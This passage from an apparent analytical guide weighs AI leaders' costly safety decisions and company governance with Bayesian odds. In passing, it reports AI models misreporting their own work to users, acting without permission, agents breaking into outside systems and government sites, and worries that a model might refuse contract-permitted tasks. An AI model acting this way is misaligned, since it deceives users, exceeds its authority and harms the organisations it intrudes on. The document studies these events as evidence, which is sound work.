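- Instalment costs: the leader takes on a series of later payments, such as a wait before using each new model.
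- Reducible costs: the leader pays at the start but can recover some of the cost through later conduct. Research into how a model works internally is expensive, but it pays off if the company goes on to use it to find faults.

In Quek's experiments, all four kinds of cost made a signal more believable when they were high, but only reducible costs did so when they were low. The experiments didn't test whether observers were right to believe the signals. Instalment costs deserve particular caution with AI companies, because a leader can get credit for announcing the whole series and then stop after the first instalment.

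Bayes' rule shows how much an act should change an outsider's mind. It is easiest to use with odds, where a 50% chance is 1 to 1 and a 75% chance is 3 to 1:

odds afterwards = odds before × (chance of the act if the leader puts safety first ÷ chance of the act if the leader doesn't)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. Suppose an outsider starts at even odds that a chief executive puts safety first, then sees an act that is three times as likely from such a leader as from other leaders. The odds become 3 to 1, a probability of 75%. A statement that AI is dangerous is much weaker evidence. If 95% of leaders who put safety first would make it, and 90% of the others would too, the ratio is 0.95 ÷ 0.90, or about 1.06, and the outsider moves from 50% to about 51%.

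The starting estimate matters too. Someone who began with only a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4, would reach odds of 3 to 4, or about 43%, after the same decision. So two reasonable people can agree on how strong the evidence is and still disagree about the leader.

Nobody can measure these percentages for a real chief executive, but an outsider can make a sensible guess by finding out what the company gave up, what else it stood to gain, and how easily it could reverse the decision. All three affect how many insincere leaders would have done the same.

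### Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms

Anthropic wanted military customers. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (February 2026) says it was the first frontier AI company to put its models on the government's classified networks. But its contracts prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to the timeline in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). In January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On February 24 he gave Amodei three days to accept that term, and Amodei refused on February 26.

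Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the department (Fortune, 2026). The company could easily afford to lose it, since it equaled about 1.2% of revenue for the first half of the year. The threats were far more serious. Hegseth said he might label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which Fortune took to mean that no company doing business with the department could use its models. Officials also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to gain more sweeping authority over Anthropic's products, according to Fortune's report on the ultimatum (2026).

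The actual damage was smaller. When the designation arrived in March, Amodei (2026) wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that it covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of contracts with the department and left the vast majority of customers unaffected. But on February 26 he couldn't have known how broadly the department would apply it. The cost that matters is the one the leader could reasonably have expected at the time, and here that included a real chance of crippling the company's growth.

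Anthropic also gained something. The Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig called its statement "a beautiful act of integrity and principle", Fortune (2026) reported, and many of the researchers and customers Anthropic wants to attract presumably agreed. Still, it is doubtful that its leaders expected praise to be worth more than the business they were putting at risk. OpenAI and xAI faced the same customer and agreed to contracts, so refusing was not simply what any AI company would have done. (A company could accept such terms and rely on other protections, so their agreement doesn't show that they were indifferent to misuse.)

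Anthropic could have ended the dispute at almost any point by accepting the terms, so it has continued to accept the losses by choice. The appeals judges who upheld the designation in September said the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks that the contract allowed (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Anthropic said it disagreed. The department's worry has some basis, because an army needs to know that its software will work. But the worry is that Anthropic's leaders might stick to their principles too firmly, which hardly suggests that they were bluffing.

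If 60% of leaders who put safety first would have refused the government, compared with 20% of other leaders, the refusal has a likelihood ratio of 3. That seems about right as evidence that Anthropic's leaders will hold to a principle when an official threatens them. It is too high as evidence that they would hold back a dangerous model while a rival sold one, because Anthropic dropped its general pause pledge in the same month as the refusal and gave competition as one reason.

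### Restricted, delayed and cancelled models

In April, Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations because it could find and exploit software flaws, so that they could secure their systems first. On June 9 it launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. By waiting, Anthropic gave up about two months of general sales of its best technology.

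It is hard to say how much of this was sacrifice. A company that sold a powerful hacking tool to everyone could expect lawsuits and government action, so caution was also in its interest. The restriction advertised the model's strength, and a company with limited computing power had reason to sell an expensive model to only a few customers. Anthropic could also lift the restriction at any time. The danger was probably real, though. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them.

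OpenAI did something similar with GPT-6 Astra. The Next Web (2026) reported that the model's hacking ability had delayed its release earlier in the year. When OpenAI launched it on September 3, it gave businesses access first so that they could fix vulnerabilities. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) compared this step to the Mythos restriction. But OpenAI planned to give paying ChatGPT users access within days, so the restriction cost it less than Anthropic's had. A staged release also becomes weaker evidence about the leader who orders it once leading companies start to treat such releases as normal.

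OpenAI's decision to scrap GPT-6.1 Astra is more unusual. The company had planned to add the model to ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex, in October. On September 28, the Wall Street Journal reported that it had cancelled the launch (Zeff, 2026, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was worse than its predecessor in two ways: it wasn't always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. OpenAI had found the model better than earlier ones at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help, so the company was giving up a stronger product.

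The timing made the decision more expensive. Jackson (2026) notes in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* that OpenAI was about to hold DevDay, its event for software developers, and that some users responded by promising to switch to Anthropic. Jackson expected some people to dismiss the announcement as hype, but pointed out that investors had been reacting badly to talk of unsafe models, which makes hype a poor explanation.

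A better alternative explanation is that GPT-6.1 Astra was a bad product. Businesses don't want software that lies about finishing the job, and a leader with no interest in catastrophic risk might have held it back to protect OpenAI's reputation, especially after its agents had attacked Hugging Face that summer. OpenAI also said it would use the same underlying model for later versions, so it kept much of what it had built. It released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, seven weeks after the cancellation. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) reported that the new version did better on several tests than GPT-6 Astra and that OpenAI charged 20% less for it. So the company gave up some weeks of sales of an upgrade, while customers could still buy GPT-6 Astra.

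OpenAI's leaders still deserve some credit, because they could have launched on time with a warning label and fixed the faults later, as software companies often do. If 60% of leaders who put safety first would have cancelled, and 35% of other leaders would have, the ratio is about 1.7. That would raise an outsider's estimate of the chance that OpenAI's leaders put safety first from 50% to 63%.

The company had also paused training of its latest models a few days earlier. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reported that this was its second halt in three months, and that it came hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had acted in unexpected ways on federal websites. OpenAI resumed training about a week later, on October 1 (华尔街见闻, *OpenAI：在加强安全措施且断开互联网连接的情况下，恢复了前沿AI训练*). A pause is weaker evidence when it follows an embarrassing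 incident, because even a cynical leader would want to be seen responding.

Companies publicise their sacrifices, so an outsider should also look for safety measures they failed to take, especially ones that required little sacrifice. Jackson writes that after OpenAI's agents accessed Australian government medical data, the company seemingly didn't tell officials for weeks. Prompt disclosure would have been easy. Suppose 90% of leaders who put safety first would have ensured it, compared with 70% of other leaders. Prompt disclosure would have been weak evidence in OpenAI's favour, with a likelihood ratio of 1.3. But the failure to disclose promptly has a ratio of 10% to 30%, or one third, which would lower an outsider's probability that the leaders put safety first from 50% to 25%. The leaders may not have known about the incident, or may have wanted to confirm the facts first, and either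 would make the delay less damning. OpenAI has since told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

### OpenAI's postponed share offering

If safety work was the real reason Altman decided not to take OpenAI public this year, the company gave up a lot for it. A listing would have raised money for computing and let employees sell their shares, and postponing it allowed Anthropic to reach public investors first.

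But OpenAI may have had other reasons to wait. Its agents had been in the news all summer for breaking into other organisations' systems, and it would have had to describe this in a prospectus to investors who were already nervous. It may also have wanted to show them better financial results. Outsiders can't rule out either explanation, because OpenAI's draft prospectus is confidential. The company also hadn't missed an announced date, so it is hard to know how long a delay Altman's decision caused. He can also change the decision as soon as conditions improve.

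If 50% of leaders who put safety first would have postponed the listing in this situation, and 45% of other leaders, then an outsider who saw a 50% chance that OpenAI's leader puts safety first would raise that estimate to 53%. The delay would be stronger evidence if OpenAI named the safety work that had to come first and then listed its shares only after finishing it.

### Google DeepMind and Meta

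This year's best-known cases all involve Anthropic or OpenAI. Neither Google DeepMind nor Meta has a comparably prominent example of giving up a finished model, a large contract or a training run for safety. Jackson mentions both, along with SpaceXAI, only as trailing companies with "huge incentives" to release their latest models despite safety concerns.

The older examples are modest. Google announced a capable chatbot called LaMDA in 2021 but did not offer the public a full product until 2023, after ChatGPT had appeared, and so lost an early lead in a very large market. But executives told staff at the time that wrong answers from a chatbot would hurt Google's reputation more than a start-up's, and a chatbot also threatened Google's search business. In 2023 Meta declined to release Voicebox, a model that could imitate a person's voice from a short recording, because of the risk of misuse.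 Meta didn't sell a product of that kind, so it gave up little.

Hearing of no costly safety decisions is evidence that a leader doesn't put safety first, but it is weaker evidence when outsiders don't hear about every such decision. Suppose 60% of leaders who put safety first would make at least one in a year, compared with 20% of other leaders, and an outsider starts out thinking a leader is 50% likely to put safety first. If outsiders always heard about these decisions, they would hear of none from 40% of the leaders who put safety first and 80% of the others, so hearing of none would lower the estimate to 33%. If they heard about only half, those figures would be 70% and 90%, and the estimate would fall only to 44%.

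Google has good reason to keep quiet about a cancelled model, because it can cover the loss from other profits and doesn't need to explain a gap to investors. A company further behind may also have had fewer occasions to hold anything back. The fairest approach is for a journalist, a legislator or someone with a job offer to ask either company to name a model it delayed or cancelled for safety reasons, with the date and the fault. Both a good answer and a refusal would be useful.

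### Anthropic's November announcement

The pretraining delay Amodei announced on November 30 is to last at least six weeks, from November to January. He said no incident had prompted it and Anthropic would extend it if necessary, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026).

He announced two other restrictions with it. After training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it in research meant to make later models more capable. It calls the wait an experiment. It has also paused the general release of new frontier models. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the pause was meant to let safety and security measures keep up with development.

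A six-week delay to its next model would cost Anthropic roughly $0.8 billion if 10% of its sales go to rivals during that time, and $2.3 billion if 30% do. These figures scale down the earlier estimate for a two-month delay. The true loss could be lower, because Anthropic can keep selling its current models and use some of the idle computers to serve customers. It could also be zero if the company makes up the time later.

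Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic leads its closest rival by three months, the delay uses up almost half of that lead.

One commenter on StanislavKrym's post about the announcement reasonably asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining one group of models and would now move on to later stages of their training, as it would have done anyway. If so, the company gave up nothing. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause, because Amodei had described it so publicly. That makes an outright lie unlikely, but a real delay could still have fallen at a convenient point in the schedule. Anthropic could answer the objection by showing outside inspectors when the training run was originally scheduled.

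The timing also made the delay less of a sacrifice. Anthropic announced it 11 days after its shares began trading. By then the company had already raised the money from its initial public offering, the largest on record according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). Amodei also published the news alongside his proposals for legislation, shortly before the start of a new Congress that is likely to want stricter rules, so it was a good moment to look responsible. On the other hand, shareholders in a newly listed company can sell at once if they dislike the decision, and Anthropic acted without waiting for its rivals or for a law.

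All of this suggests a likelihood ratio of perhaps 2 for Anthropic's delay, which takes an outsider from even odds to 67%. The delay deserves a higher ratio than OpenAI's pauses because it did not follow an incident, and a lower one than the refusal of the Pentagon's terms because it put the company in much less danger. If Anthropic extends the delay in January because its security is still not good enough, the ratio should rise, since an extension would be harder to explain as a natural gap in the schedule.

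### What the delay does for safety

The AI Futures Project estimates that the six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or 5–7% of the delay, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The effect is small mainly because Anthropic hasn't stopped its research. Its staff can still run smaller experiments and look for better training methods, so the run that starts in January should benefit from six more weeks of improvements.

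Amodei and Lifland could therefore both be right, because they are measuring different things. Amodei compares the delay with Anthropic's lead over its rivals, which is a measure of cost. Lifland's group estimates when AI will become dangerous, which is one measure of the effect on risk. If both are right, Anthropic has made a substantial sacrifice for very little extra time.

The 14-day wait has attracted less attention but could do more. If Anthropic keeps to it throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, the project's model suggests it would delay the full automation of that research by a median of about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. The wait is more effective because it applies to every new model and slows the process by which each model helps build the next. A wait of 60 to 90 days, which Amodei wants the law to require, would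 delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and that of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five. Lifland's figures assume that such a law takes effect in January 2027 and covers every small improvement, and he stresses that they are highly uncertain.

These estimates leave out some of what the six weeks might achieve. If Anthropic uses the time to make its weights much harder to steal, it could prevent a thief from getting a dangerous model, which may be worth more than a few days' delay. Better alignment may also be worth more than that. The most useful things to check in January are therefore which attackers the new security can stop, which alignment tests the company added, and whether anyone outside the company confirmed the results.

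A sacrifice for safety can even increase risk if it lets a less careful rival take the lead, as in the earlier example of one company pausing alone. The public would then be worse off, even though the leaders had shown that they cared enough about safety to give something up for it.

The other cases also look different when judged by their effects. Anthropic took a great risk in refusing the Pentagon's terms, but the Pentagon could turn to other suppliers, so the refusal may have done little to limit surveillance or autonomous weapons. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra but kept selling GPT-6 Astra. Jackson notes that on the day of the cancellation, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra had carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. By contrast, KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*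 reports that OpenAI's week-long halt in September ended with a ban on internet access during frontier training. That probably cost the company much less than cancelling a model, but it closes a route that a model in training could use to reach other people's systems.

Whether to give more weight to what a company gave up for safety or to the effect of doing so depends on what you are deciding. Someone considering a job with Amodei or Altman mostly wants to know how they will behave the next time safety requires a sacrifice, so what they gave up in the past is the better guide. A legislator should care more about the effect, because a sacrifice that delays the danger by only three days is no substitute for a rule, even if it is sincere.

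## Find out who can overrule the chief executive

A chief executive who can cancel a launch for safety reasons can usually order one too, and a successor may have different priorities. An outsider should therefore find out whether anybody else could stop a dangerous release against the chief executive's wishes. Five questions cover most of this:

1. Who appoints and dismisses the chief executive? It is usually the board of directors, so the reader also needs to know who picks the directors.
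2. Who sees safety evidence without going through the chief executive? A board that reads only management's summaries won't learn what management left out.
3. Who can stop a release, as opposed to advising against it?
4. Who can change these rules, and by what vote?
5. Who could defeat a decision in practice? Investors can withhold money, staff can leave, and a supplier can cut off computing power or hire the staff.

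The certificate of incorporation shows which shareholders elect which directors, and anyone can order a Delaware company's certificate from the state. Listed companies also publish a prospectus and an annual proxy statement that names who holds the most votes. Safety frameworks usually name the person who approves a release. Agreements among shareholders may contain the most important clauses, but they often stay private.

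### How OpenAI's board dismissed Altman and lost

In 2023 OpenAI seemed to have an unusually strong check on its chief executive. The board of a nonprofit controlled the company, its directors owed their duty to the nonprofit's mission instead of to investors, and a majority of them could dismiss Altman. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion and supplied OpenAI's computing power, but it had no seat on the board. The check failed within five days:

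- Friday, November 17: Four of the six directors dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They also removed Greg Brockman as chair, and he resigned. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. Microsoft learned of the decision just before the public did.
- The weekend: Investors and senior staff pressed the directors to bring Altman back. The directors negotiated with him, then hired Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch, to replace Murati.
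- Monday, November 20: Microsoft said it would hire Altman and Brockman to run a new research group. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to follow them unless the board resigned. Murati signed the letter, and so did Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors who had dismissed Altman.
- Late on Tuesday, November 21: OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

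No court overturned the dismissal, and the lawyers who later reviewed it concluded that the directors had acted within their powers. But if nearly everyone had left, the directors would have controlled a company with almost no researchers. Microsoft's offer made it safe for staff to leave, and they also had a financial reason to want Altman back. OpenAI had been arranging for them to sell shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion, and a collapsing company probably could not have completed the sale. The directors gave employees only one vague sentence to explain why they had dismissed him.

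The crisis is weaker evidence about safety decisions than people often assume. The review found that a breakdown in trust, not concern about AI safety, led to the dismissal (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). If the directors had blocked one dangerous model and published the test results, many of the same employees might have supported them. Still, a board that may have to dismiss a chief executive needs evidence it can show to staff, a successor who will stay, and some assurance that the main supplier won't hire everyone away.

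### OpenAI since the 2025 restructuring

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept 26% of the shares and the power to appoint and remove every director of the business. A memorandum with California's attorney general confirms this power. According to Stokel-Walker, the memorandum also lets the foundation's Safety and Security Committee halt a release even if the model meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds.

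For routine decisions, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses each model and recommends safeguards. Altman, or someone in his place, then decides whether the model is safe enough to release. He can therefore overrule the group, and the Future of Life Institute has recommended that OpenAI take this power away from its leadership.

The override may be worth keeping, because an advisory group can be wrong and one person should be accountable for the decision. But the committee then needs to hear about every override before the model is released. OpenAI's 2025 framework lets the committee review decisions and require reports from the leadership, so what the committee learns depends heavily on the people it is supposed to check. OpenAI could largely fix this by having the advisory group send its recommendations straight to the committee. The company has been rewriting the framework since August,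 and readers can look for such a rule in the new version.

The foundation's independence is also in doubt, because most of its directors sit on the company's board too. Altman was on both boards when the restructuring took effect. Ellen Aprill, an expert on nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that the settlement protects the mission better than earlier proposals did, but that for directors with both roles "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Two directors are partial exceptions. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, serves only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who used to work at OpenAI, joined that board in September 2026 and attends the company's board meetings without a vote.

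If the foundation's directors tried to dismiss Altman, they would have about the same legal power as the old board and probably face more resistance, because employees now hold shares in a company that hopes to list at a valuation in the trillions. But Microsoft's position is weaker, since OpenAI buys computing power from more suppliers than it did in 2023. The committee's power to halt a single release looks easier to use, because staff could accept a delay without choosing between their boss and the board. A journalist could ask OpenAI whether the committee took any part in cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra, or has ever changed a release date.

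### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects four of Anthropic's seven directors. It does this through a single Class T share, which pays nothing. The trust has five seats for trustees with no financial interest in the company. The trustees choose their own successors, although Anthropic's founders helped to pick the first trustees.

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, listed four trustees in October, with one seat empty. The chair is Neil Shah, who runs a global health charity. The others are Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US Federal Reserve; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not like an AI safety body, which seems fair. Trustees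 like these could probably recognise a badly run company but would need help judging whether a test of a model's alignment was any good.

The trust's main power is indirect. According to Anthropic's prospectus, the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). To stop a release, they would normally have to persuade or replace the directors they had elected, who would then have to overrule Amodei. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he hadn't seen any explicit requirement for management to leave such decisions to the board. The one exception is that the board and the trust must approve certain risk reports, as mentioned earlier.

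The trust may have other powers that outsiders can't see. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal report, reports that the trust can block important decisions but that Anthropic has not disclosed the terms. The blogger loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, found one relevant right in the company's certificate of incorporation. Anthropic must tell the trust in advance about certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, which gives the trustees time to act through their directors.

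The trust's majority on the board has already lapsed once. In April, Anthropic announced that directors appointed by the trust had become a majority, in a statement quoted by the business ethics professor Ewan Kingston. One of them, Jay Kreps, resigned in May, and his seat was still empty in late October. That left three directors from the trust and three others: Amodei, his sister Daniela, who is Anthropic's president, and Yasmin Razavi of the investment firm Spark Capital. Under the certificate then in force, loops found, the chief executive broke ties unless he had a conflict of interest. So for about five months, Amodei could have won a vote on a release against every director the trust had chosen, as long as the other two supported him. He probably couldn't have broken a tie over his own dismissal, but a tied vote would not have removed him.

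Outsiders also don't know exactly how hard it would be to weaken the trust. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes a rule that let a large enough majority of stockholders change the arrangement without the trustees' consent. But the certificate that loops examined required the trust's consent to convert its special share. Loops concludes that any way of dismantling the trust without its consent must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic has not published. A legislator inclined to rely on the trust should ask to see that agreement first.

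### What changed when Anthropic listed

The November listing gave the founders control over everything that the trust doesn't control. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds a single Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters and elects the three directors whom the trust doesn't choose. Before the listing, outside investors with preferred shares elected one of those three, Razavi, but they have lost that right. According to the prospectus, buyers of ordinary shares "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any vote.

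Amodei doesn't control the founders' share alone. The founders decide by majority how to vote it, so he and his sister need at least two of the other five. If the founders can't form a majority, the share follows the votes of the ordinary shareholders. The share disappears once the company that holds it has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the board will then split into three groups with staggered three-year terms, which would stop anyone from replacing all the directors at once.

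A less noticed change limits the trust's power over its fourth director. 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report, describes one of the trust's four seats as "designated". If the trustees fill that seat, or remove its holder without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can reject the decision and send it to a vote of Anthropic's employees.

The designated seat decides who has a majority, because the founders choose three directors and the trust freely chooses three. This may be why Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Daniela Amodei sits on the nominating committee. Nasdaq usually requires such committees to be independent, but it exempts companies with a controlling shareholder. Employees might well vote for safety, since many joined Anthropic because of it. But in 2023 OpenAI's employees backed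 their chief executive almost unanimously, and Anthropic's employees also own shares that could lose value if there were a long delay.

The board also has a safety and risk committee. In October its members were Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Both hold board seats that the trust fills, so the committee could be a good route for evidence that management would rather not pass on. Someone with a job offer from Anthropic could ask whether safety researchers ever brief the committee without a senior executive in the room.

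Suppliers have little formal power at Anthropic, because Amazon and Google hold mainly shares without votes. But a supplier can have influence without a vote, as Microsoft did in 2023 when it had none on OpenAI's board. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Broadcom supplies Anthropic with computing equipment, offers to lend it money towards the payments, and bought about $1 billion of its stock in November. Google had agreed to provide up to $20 billion more in financing, under certain conditions, and used half of that for its latest purchase of shares. Anthropic has plenty of cash for now, so a threat to withhold money would be fairly weak, while a threat to withhold computing equipment would be harder to resist.

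### What public benefit directors owe, and who can sue them

Delaware law makes it easy for Anthropic's directors to meet their duty to balance profit against the company's other obligations. A court will uphold their decision to delay or launch a model if they informed themselves, they had no conflicting interest, and some person of ordinary, sound judgement would have approved it. They must report to stockholders at least every two years on how the company has promoted its public benefit.

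Under this status, investors can sue the board but will rarely win, although 凤凰网 describes it as protecting the board from lawsuits by angry investors. To enforce the balancing duty, they need to hold 2% of the company's shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. At Anthropic's value of roughly $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading, 2% would be $35 billion. The listing lowered the requirement to $2 million, or about 24,000 shares at the offer price, so many more investors can now bring such a claim. They could use it to argue for more caution or for less.

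People who own no shares can't bring this suit, because the directors owe them no duty under this law. Someone harmed by a reckless release could still sue under ordinary law, but only after the harm has occurred.

OpenAI's directors have a stricter duty. When they decide questions of safety and security, they must consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests, a condition that Delaware's attorney general set for the 2025 restructuring. State officials can also hold the foundation to its charitable purpose, which gives the public a representative that it lacks at Anthropic. Musk tried to do this privately by suing OpenAI, but a federal jury ruled against him in May, according to Fortune (2026).

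According to a paper by Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School, described in the same article, only OpenAI, Anthropic and the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's have ever given guardians of a mission the power to override investors. Ben & Jerry's kept an independent board for its social mission when Unilever bought it in 2000. In 2021 the ice cream maker decided to stop selling in Israeli-occupied territory, and a year later Unilever sold the Israeli business over the board's objection. Fried argues that making OpenAI a public benefit corporation doesn't solve the underlying problem. The precedents suggest that guardians of a mission can lose to people who control the money or the staff, but three companies are too few to show how often.

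### Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI

Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet, an ordinary corporation whose founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold a little over half the votes. Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, could overrule Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, and the board could overrule Pichai. DeepMind spent years negotiating for a more independent legal structure, but the Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had ended the talks without agreeing to one. The Future of Life Institute found it unclear which internal body, if any, could halt a release without the executives' agreement. An outsider judging Google on safety therefore needs to consider more than Hassabis.

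At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg holds nearly all the formal power. He is both chair and chief executive, and his special shares give him about 60% of the votes, though he owns only about a seventh of the company. He can replace any director who opposes him, so the board can't stop him for long. A Meta safety team could still persuade him, and a regulator could stop him.

Musk has even more control over SpaceXAI. Before xAI joined SpaceX, he held almost 79% of SpaceX's votes, according to its filings with the US communications regulator. xAI also shows how easily a founder can remove a legal safeguard. Musk set it up in 2023 as a benefit corporation, Nevada's version of the public benefit form, and it had given up that status by May 2024. CNBC reported the change more than a year later. Outsiders who rely on a company's legal form should therefore recheck the state register from time to time.

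### When founder control makes a company safer

Founders who control the votes can delay a model without worrying that shareholders will replace them. The invented chief executive of Halden launched partly because her board threatened to replace her, and a founder in Amodei's position has much less to fear. Founder control is increasingly common. Lichtenberg cites figures from Jay Ritter, a finance professor, showing that 41% of the companies that went public in the US in 2025 had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10% over the previous four and a half decades. Technology companies with multiple share classes beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, but those returns are not evidence about safety.

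The same votes also protect a reckless founder. Zuckerberg spent tens of billions of dollars on virtual reality while many investors objected, and he could ignore them in the same way if they objected to a dangerous model. Investors sometimes object to danger because a disaster could bring lawsuits and destroy the value of their shares.

A made-up example shows how to weigh the two arguments. Suppose a company is planning a dangerous launch, and there is a probability *c* that the founder wants to stop it. If the founder has full control, the company stops the launch with probability *c*. If others can overrule the founder, suppose that investors force through 60% of the launches the founder wants to stop, and an independent board blocks 30% of the launches the founder wants to make. The company then stops the launch with probability 0.4*c* + 0.3(1 − *c*).

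Founder control is safer in this case if *c* is more than one third. If the board were better and blocked 60% of the launches the founder wanted, *c* would have to be more than one half. So the better the independent check, the more an outsider has to trust the founder before founder control looks safer.

A company could also protect its founder from investors and keep the independent board. At *c* = 0.5, it would stop the launch 65% of the time, compared with 50% under full founder control and 35% with the board and no protection from investors. Anthropic's structure is meant to work roughly this way, with the founders outvoting the shareholders and the trust's directors outvoting the founders. It works only if those directors would overrule Amodei when it mattered. Frazier calls the choice of trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". Someone who already trusts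 Amodei should still want the trust to fill its empty board seat and Anthropic to publish the trust agreement, because the founders' control could last for decades and people can change in that time.

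## Weigh the testimony of current and former staff

Directors and regulators often learn about a safety problem only because an employee discloses it. A researcher may know that a test ended two days early, that a manager cut a warning from a report, or that the chief executive promised the same computers to two teams. None of this appears in a safety framework or a prospectus. But employees can misremember, resent a boss or own valuable shares, so outsiders need a way to tell strong testimony from weak.

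### Five questions about an account

1. Is it first-hand? A person who sat in the meeting is a better source than one who heard about it afterwards.
2. Are there documents from the time? Messages and minutes stay the same when a witness later falls out with the company.
3. Is it independent of other accounts? Three people who heard a story from the same manager amount to one source.
4. Is it against the speaker's interest? Praise from an employee with shares costs nothing, and neither does criticism from a competitor.
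5. Is it specific enough to check? An inspector could confirm that a company tested a model for five days instead of the planned twenty, but not that its leaders are "reckless".

An oath adds a penalty for lying, though it doesn't improve anyone's memory.

People often overlook whether accounts are independent, which makes a large difference. Suppose an account of a lie is twice as likely to emerge about a dishonest leader as about an honest one. An outsider who starts at 50% should put the chance of dishonesty at 67% after one account and 89% after three independent ones. If the second and third witnesses only repeat the first, the chance stays at 67%.

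### Who speaks out and who stays quiet

Employees who think their leaders are reckless are more likely to resign, and journalists are more likely to interview someone who resigned in protest than someone who left to move house. The public therefore hears a lot from the unhappiest employees. The employees who remain are also a skewed sample. They own shares, they need their managers' approval to use the best models and computers, and they usually like their colleagues. Some stay because they have looked closely at their leaders' conduct and approve of it, but an outsider can't easily tell which ones.

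OpenAI's staff letter of November 2023, which demanded Sam Altman's return, shows that a display of loyalty can be misleading. Ilya Sutskever signed it even though he had recently accused Altman in writing of a pattern of lying. He later testified that he signed to keep the company from being destroyed, according to CBS News' *OpenAI chief Sam Altman takes stand in court bout with Elon Musk* (2026). The letter was good evidence that employees wanted OpenAI to survive, but much weaker evidence that they trusted Altman.

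A single resignation is weak evidence too, at least at a large company. For example, two companies might each have 3,000 employees, of whom 2% at the careful company and 20% at the careless one think the leaders are reckless. If each of these critics has a 5% chance of resigning publicly, the careful company has a 95% chance of at least one public resignation and the careless company is almost certain to have one, so seeing one barely helps to tell them apart. The number of resignations differs much more clearly, with 3 expected at the careful company and 30 at the careless one. Real resignations come in clusters, because one person's example encourages others, so even the count needs some caution. The person's allegations usually matter more than their departure.

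### What colleagues have said about Sam Altman

No other AI leader has faced as much testimony from former colleagues as Altman. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published a 16,000-word investigation of him in the New Yorker in April 2026. They had talked to more than 100 people connected to him and repeatedly to Altman himself. In WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman's Trust Issues at OpenAI*, Farrow said most of their sources felt they couldn't rely on what Altman told them, even about trivial things.

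The reporters also obtained the memos that Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, had prepared for the board before it dismissed Altman in 2023. He had compiled about seventy pages of Slack messages and personnel documents, according to Techzine, and the first item on one list was "Lying". Farrow and Marantz found many small incidents in the memos but no single decisive piece of evidence. Sutskever and the directors thought the incidents together showed that Altman should not control such a powerful technology.

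It helps to sort a record like this into acts that nobody denies, conversations that people remember differently, and opinions about Altman's character.

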